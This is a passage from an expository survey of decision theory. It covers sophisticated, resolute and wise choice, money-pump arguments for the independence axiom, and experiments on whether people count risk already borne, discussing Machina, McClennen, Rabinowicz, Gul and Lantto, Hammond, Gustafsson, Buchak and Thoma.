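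This is a good answer to the claim that resoluteness is impossible, since people do sometimes keep resolutions they are tempted to break, but a weaker one to the claim that keeping this particular resolution is irrational. The advantage McClennen points to exists at 8.55, when the agent compares whole plans. By 9.05 the agent has already turned down the sure sum, and taking A earns it nothing more for having been resolute.

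Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, discusses the same question for agents with circular preferences, who prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. In his view, rationality applies to each action separately, not to a whole series. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), also rejects the appeal to resoluteness. But Rabinowicz also holds that being open to exploitation does not by itself show that an agent's preferences are irrational. If that is also true of agents who violate independence, the fee doesn't prove that the sophisticated agent is irrational.

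### Wise choice

A sophisticated agent fits its plan to its later preferences, while a resolute agent does the reverse. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, argues that the two policies conflict only because each side makes an unnecessary assumption. Defenders of sophisticated choice assume separability, so they predict that the agent will choose after a white ball as if it had no plan. Defenders of resolute choice assume reduction to a single choice, so they tell the agent to adopt whichever plan it would pick if it could settle everything at once. Rabinowicz rejects both assumptions and calls the resulting policy wise choice, in which the agent predicts its later choices but allows that adopting a plan may change what it later prefers.

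At the urn with Q = $1M, a wise agent first notes that the plan to draw and take A is worth 1, which is better than .995. It then asks what it would want at 9.05 if it had adopted that plan. Suppose that adopting a plan adds a fixed bonus to the planned option when the agent reaches the node. Without the bonus, B is ahead of A by .65. With a bonus of .7, the agent will prefer A, so the plan is feasible, and the agent draws and then willingly takes A. With a bonus of .5, it would still prefer B, so it takes the sure sum, as a sophisticated agent would.

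A bonus that is large enough in one tree may be too small in another. If the $5M in B is replaced with a bigger prize whose utility is 2.9, the plan with A is still slightly better at the start than the plan with the new gamble, at 1 against .9991. But after a white ball the new gamble is worth about 2.4, so even an agent with a bonus of .7 will take it. Foreseeing this, the agent would accept a sure sum worth .9995 instead of drawing. The agent therefore violates separability in the original tree, where it takes A although it would prefer B if it faced the choice afresh, and reduction in the new tree, where it passes up a plan that it would have chosen in a single decision.

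Rabinowicz treats adjustment as a matter of degree, so wise choice covers a range of agents. An agent that cannot adjust at all is sophisticated, and one that can adjust to any plan acts as a resolute agent would. How far an agent can adjust is partly a psychological question. The agent also has to judge its own capacity correctly, because if it overestimates the bonus, it will turn down the sure sum and then take B, as a naive agent does.

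It is less clear how far an agent ought to adjust. The agent learns nothing new about A or B by adopting a plan. The usefulness of preferring A later is a reason to want that preference, but it doesn't make A any better once the white ball is drawn. An agent might simply care about keeping their resolutions, but Hammond would count a kept resolution as a consequence, so this agent would not be a counterexample to his principle.

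Wise choice weakens the argument that violating independence is costly. The agents with bonuses of .7 and .5 start with the same preferences over lotteries, yet only one pays the fee. The loss therefore depends on both the violation of independence and how the agent's preferences respond to its plans.

### A weaker form of consequentialism

The economists Gul and Lantto formalize their objection to Machina's rule as a condition they call weak consequentialism. It is weaker than separability and applies only when an agent reaches a node at which every lottery on offer was also available at the start. If one of those lotteries was a best choice at the start, it must still be a best choice at that node.

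They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when its preferences satisfy betweenness, which means that if it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. They assume that the agent acts on complete, transitive and continuous preferences and prefers higher chances of better prizes.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and nothing else in the tree is better. It can take X at once or take a gamble that gives it either Y or a further choice between X and Y. X is a best choice at the start, so by weak consequentialism it is still a best choice at the later node. Taking the gamble and then choosing X if possible must therefore be one of the best plans. This plan yields a mixture of X and Y, so the mixture is as good as X. Gul and Lantto need a longer argument to rule out the case in which the mixture is better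 than both.

The squaring agent fails the test because it is indifferent between $1M and the gamble G but values an even mixture of them at only .85. Its problem at the urn has the same cause. When Q = $1M, the plan with B is a mixture of B and A. Under Gul and Lantto's assumptions, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer any such mixture to A, but the squaring agent prefers A to the mixture.

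Other agents make the Allais choices and satisfy betweenness. One such agent assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and gives $0 eleven times the weight of each other outcome. To value a gamble, it multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight and utility, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the outcomes' probabilities, each multiplied by its weight.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
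|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1.09 / 1.10 | .991 |
| a₃ | .20 / 10.00 | .020 |
| a₄ | .11 / 9.90 | .011 |

Betweenness holds because mixing two lotteries with the same average leaves the average unchanged. When the agent compares A and B afresh, A is worth 1 and B about .952. So when Q = $1M, it takes A after a white ball, as planned, whether or not it counts borne risk. When Q = $0, it plans to take B, and it will keep to that plan only if it still counts the .89 chance of $0. If it were separable and sophisticated, it would pay a small fee to be tied to B. Betweenness therefore does not protect every agent from the kind of loss McClennen described.

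Betweenness makes planning easier. Gul and Lantto describe a commuter who has two equally good plans. One is to drive in the rain and cycle in the sun, and the other is to take the bus in the rain and walk in the sun. Under betweenness, driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good, so the commuter can choose for each kind of weather separately. The squaring agent could not do this when it had to choose between G and $1M after a coin toss.

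Gul and Lantto also give a procedure for finding a nearly best lottery under a slightly stronger continuity assumption. The agent takes the sum halfway between the worst and best prizes and checks which lotteries are worth at least that much to it. If any are, it keeps only those and moves to the upper half of the range. If none are, it keeps them all and moves to the lower half. It then repeats the check at the new midpoint. With prizes from $0 to $5M, ten rounds leave only lotteries whose cash value is within about $5,000 of the best. Each check takes one expected utility calculation, with a utility function that depends on the sum being tested.

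Their result partly supports Machina, since it allows an agent to violate independence and let borne risk affect some later choices. But weak consequentialism excludes many dynamically consistent ways of valuing lotteries, including the squaring rule. Hammond's side can therefore still claim that how a person ought to choose in decision trees limits what they may reasonably prefer in a single choice.

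## Experiments and coherence arguments, 2000 to 2026

Machina and McClennen described agents that violate the independence axiom and still carry out their plans. Experimenters have since tested whether people choose this way, and philosophers have argued over whether a rational person may do so.

### Choosing after surviving a risk

Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* take more or less risk depending on their earlier luck, but lucky and unlucky contestants also face different prizes. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) held the prizes fixed by giving all subjects the same choice, between £8 for sure and a 0.8 chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first faced a risk, with a one-in-four chance of reaching the choice, and otherwise got nothing. Some of them picked one of eight squares on a screen, six of which were losing squares.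 The rest picked six of eight squares, one after another, with only one losing square among the eight.

Many people prefer a sure £8 to a .8 chance of £14 but prefer a .20 chance of £14 to a .25 chance of £8. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and it violates independence much as the Allais choices do. Someone who has this pattern and counts risk already borne will still compare .20 with .25 after surviving that risk, and so will choose the gamble on £14. Machina's rule therefore predicts more gambling among the survivors.

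| Earlier risk | Subjects | Reached the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One square | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six squares | 167 | 46 | 52% |

The survivors gambled slightly less, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Yet the subjects did not generally maximise expected utility. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 54% preferred a .75 chance of £30 to a sure £18, and 88% preferred a .15 chance of £30 to a .20 chance of £18. If most subjects had counted borne risk in full, gambling among the survivors should have risen by a similar amount, about 34 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the actual change runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 11, so the experiment rules out a rise that large but not a small effect. Only four of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

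The test can detect whether people count borne risk only if they show the common ratio effect. The squaring agent would make the same choice in every group whether or not it counted borne risk, because a one-in-four chance of continuing divides the value of both options by sixteen.

### Hedging against unknown odds

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, tested separability and dynamic consistency in the same people under ambiguity, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people prefer bets with known odds, even when this violates the sure-thing principle. That principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities, holds that if two options give the same result when some event occurs, the choice between them should not depend on what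 that result is.

The experiment took place in Rotterdam with 157 subjects and a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even cards had the same mix. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, and a match paid €10. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards wins on 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix, while betting on red for both wins on 66.

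The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. If the card was odd, blue now wins on an unknown number of the 100 odd cards and red wins on 33, so a person who dislikes ambiguity and chooses afresh will switch to red. A person who still counts the even cards will stay with blue, because blue completes a bet with known odds.

A separate test identified 51 subjects as averse to ambiguity. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. The experimenters call separability consequentialism, and tested it by comparing the last choice with a bet on a similar bag with no history. Eighteen of the 51 avoided the conflict by betting on red throughout, giving up one winning card in 200. The conflict is clearest among the 22 who had hedged at the start, of whom 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. But the subjects did not know that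 they would get a second choice, so we can't tell from the results how many would have foreseen the switch or resolved not to make it.

Both experiments suggest that few people take account of the risks they have already borne in the way Machina's rule requires. This counts against the rule as a description of behaviour, but it does not show that the people who switched were right to switch. A defender of expected utility who treats the common Allais choices as a mistake can't consistently treat the common response to past risk as evidence of what is rational.

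### Hammond's appeal to regret

Hammond returned to rationality in his 2022 paper, now defining it as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences, meaning those that result from a mistake the agent could have recognised beforehand. Winning nothing from a sensible gamble is not regrettable in this sense, because it is only bad luck.

For each finite set F of available lotteries, a function R picks out the regrettable ones, R(F), which may be none of them but never all. Applied to pairs, R gives a preference relation. Hammond calls preferences prerational if some rule of behaviour leads, at every node n of every finite tree, to exactly the lotteries in

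F(n) \ R(F(n)),

that is, the lotteries still available at n minus the regrettable ones. The trees may include events without given probabilities, so there is a separate R for each event that the agent may have learned about.

Hammond proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle. If prerational preferences also satisfy continuity and some conditions on how they relate across states of the world, they take an expected utility form in which every state has a positive subjective probability. He says the theorem excludes the preferences that Machina defended, among others.

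The squaring agent fails the test at Raiffa's urn when Q = $1M. At the start, a₂ is regrettable because a₁ is available, and after a white ball is drawn, A is regrettable because B is available. No rule can avoid both a₂ and A, since avoiding a₂ means taking A.

But A is regrettable after a white ball only because R depends only on the lotteries still available and the event the agent has learned. Machina's agent would regret taking B. To represent this agent, R would also have to depend on the prizes on the branches the agent missed, and then the theorem would no longer yield independence. Hammond rules this out when he introduces continuation subtrees, writing that someone who reaches a node "is confronted in effect with a fresh" decision tree. Machina denies that the tree is fresh. Avoiding regret is attractive, but it supports independence only if we already accept separability.

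### Gustafsson's money pumps

A coherence argument is meant to show that violating an axiom is irrational because it leads the agent to choose an option worse than another available one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives arguments of this kind for the independence axiom. In each one, the agent knows the whole decision tree in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

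Suppose the squaring agent already holds a₁, in the form of a lottery that gives $1M if an orange ball is drawn and A if a white one is drawn. Someone offers to exchange it for the same lottery minus a small fee on every outcome. If the agent refuses and draws a white ball, it can swap A for B. The agent foresees that it would swap, so it pays the fee instead. Whichever ball it draws, it ends up poorer than if it had refused both offers.

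This is essentially the fee that McClennen's sophisticated agent pays, but Gustafsson is more careful about what foresight requires. Critics ask why an agent should trust itself to choose rationally at a node it can reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson's tree avoids this problem because the predicted first move, paying the fee, leaves no further choices. If refusing to pay were not a mistake, the agent would still be rational when it reached the white ball, and it would swap A for B. Since it could foresee this, refusing would be a mistake after all.

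A second tree applies to the Allais choices without assuming anything about how the agent ranks A and B on their own. Someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, the agent holds a₄ and can pay $2 to swap it for a₃. After tails, it holds a₂ and can pay $2 to swap it for a₁. Before the toss, it can pay $1 to cancel both later offers.

An agent with the Allais preferences will make either swap if it evaluates the offer afresh. But an even chance of a₄ or a₂ gives the same overall probabilities as an even chance of a₃ or a₁: .05 for $5M, .50 for $1M and .45 for $0. The agent foresees that the swaps would cost it $2 without changing these probabilities, so it pays $1 to prevent them, although it could have paid nothing by refusing every offer.

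Gustafsson assumes separability in both trees. Machina's agent rejects it and compares complete plans. With the squaring rule, and leaving out the fees, the plans in the coin tree have these values:

| Plan | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | .55 | .05 | .305 |
| Swap after heads and after tails | .55 | .05 | .305 |
| Swap after heads only | .545 | .10 | .307 |
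| Swap after tails only | .555 | 0 | .308 |

Machina's agent refuses the first offer, keeps a₄ after heads and pays $2 for a₁ after tails. It may spend money, but it gets a lottery it prefers to the one it started with, so this is an ordinary purchase.

The first tree shows only that an agent should not prefer A to B while preferring the mixture with B to the mixture with A. Full independence also rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between the mixtures. For this case, Gustafsson replaces A with a slightly worse lottery A⁻ that the agent still prefers to B. The mixture with A⁻ is worse than the mixture with A, and therefore worse than the mixture with B. The agent now prefers A⁻ to B but the mixture with B to the mixture with A⁻, so the argument from the first tree applies. This step assumes transitivity and that making one possible prize worse makes a mixture worse, a principle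 even Buchak accepts.

### Resolute choice and sunk costs

To defend separability, Gustafsson considers several ways an agent might stick to a plan. It might follow the plan against its preference at the time, but he thinks this is irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. It might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, as Rabinowicz's wise agent does. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to escape exploitation, something was wrong with the original ones. Or adopting the plan might make the agent unable to depart from it. In that case, binding oneself is an extra option that the tree should have included, and the exploiter can choose a tree without it.

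The agent might also care about its history for its own sake, for example by preferring to keep to its plan or to avoid being exploited. The descriptions of the outcomes would then have to include that history. Gustafsson classes Machina's proposal with views of this kind. He objects that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational. He accepts that the mother should refuse a second toss, but explains this by redescribing the outcomes.

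Machina's agent does not quite fit this description. Its outcomes are sums of money, and it cares about the whole lottery, not about whether it kept a plan or escaped an exploiter. Gustafsson could still say that the .89 chance of $1M is a sunk cost once the white ball is drawn. This is plausible, since nothing the agent can still win depends on that chance. But it is a claim about what people may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that such restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The money pumps depend on this claim and add no support for it.

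### Which plans are available

The philosopher R. A. Briggs made a related objection to Buchak's theory, using a character called Rhoda who, like the squaring agent, squares probabilities. In the urn example with Q = $1M, suppose Rhoda can either choose between A and B before the draw or accept a small bonus to see the ball first. A sophisticated Rhoda declines the bonus and chooses A in advance, because she foresees that she would take B after seeing a white ball. She would have done better, whichever ball was drawn, by accepting the bonus and then taking A. Briggs argues that this plan was available because Rhoda could have taken each step in it.

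Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that this objection combines two incompatible views of agency. On one view, a person is a series of momentary selves, as in Karni and Safra's model. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this view, but no self ever has the option "see the ball, then take A". Rhoda's situation resembles a game in which two players each respond rationally to the other, yet both do worse than they could have done together. On the other view, a single person extends through time and chooses whole plans. The better plan is then available, and Rhoda can resolve to take A because she has no reason to treat her later choice as fixed.

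Buchak agrees that a naive Rhoda would be irrational. She also accepts that people must reject her theory if they both require sophisticated choice and think it irrational to end up with less than another sequence of choices would have given.

Gustafsson disputes such comparisons with games. He argues that the players in the standard examples want different things, whereas the momentary selves have the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate. But selves who rank lotteries the same way can still disagree about what to do, as they do before and after the draw from the urn.

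His better reply is that only Rhoda's own preferences stop her from following the plan, and those preferences are what the argument is meant to criticise. But her preferences over lotteries are not the only cause, since Machina's agent ranks the lotteries the same way and would accept the bonus, see the white ball and take A. Rhoda loses because she violates independence while choosing separably, and her loss does not show which of the two she should give up.

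### Thoma on what counts as an end

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma starts from the idea that instrumental rationality is taking the best means to one's ends. She argues that the case for separability fails whether an agent's ends include lotteries themselves or only their outcomes.

If lotteries are ends in themselves, the right choice depends on which lotteries matter. If only the lotteries still available matter, the squaring agent does nothing wrong by taking B after a white ball, even though this spoils its original plan. If the lotteries available at the start still matter, as Machina's remark about consumed risk suggests, it should take A. Hammond's argument requires the agent to meet both standards. An agent that cares about both has a conflict to manage, but Thoma sees no instrumental reason why it must change its preferences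 to remove the conflict.

Treating lotteries as ends also weakens the objection to paying a fee. A person might want certainty so much that they would accept a guaranteed result worse than every possible outcome of a gamble. If that desire is one of their ends, the choice is not instrumentally irrational.

If only outcomes are ends, paying an unnecessary fee is a mistake, because it makes every outcome worse. But the agent's preference for B over A is then not an end. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who cares only about the number of cookies it eats and must choose between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Preferring more cookies does not determine how much risk it should take, so either choice seems rational. By the same reasoning, the squaring agent may take A after a white ball even though it prefers B. It can therefore refuse to pay the fee, keep to its plan and retain its preferences.

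Gustafsson would object that this means acting against an all-things-considered preference. The two philosophers disagree about what such a preference represents. For Gustafsson, it takes into account everything the agent cares about at the time. But if only outcomes are ends, the preference may be just one of several acceptable ways of pursuing them, and the agent can set it aside when following it would lead to a sure loss.

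Thoma's defence does not cover Hammond's potential addict, whose preferences over the outcomes themselves change after taking the drug. She thinks resisting such a change may be instrumentally irrational. Her argument gives only limited support to the Allais choices. If preferences between lotteries are not ends, an agent may rationally choose a₁ and a₃, but it may also set those preferences aside and choose as an expected utility maximiser would.
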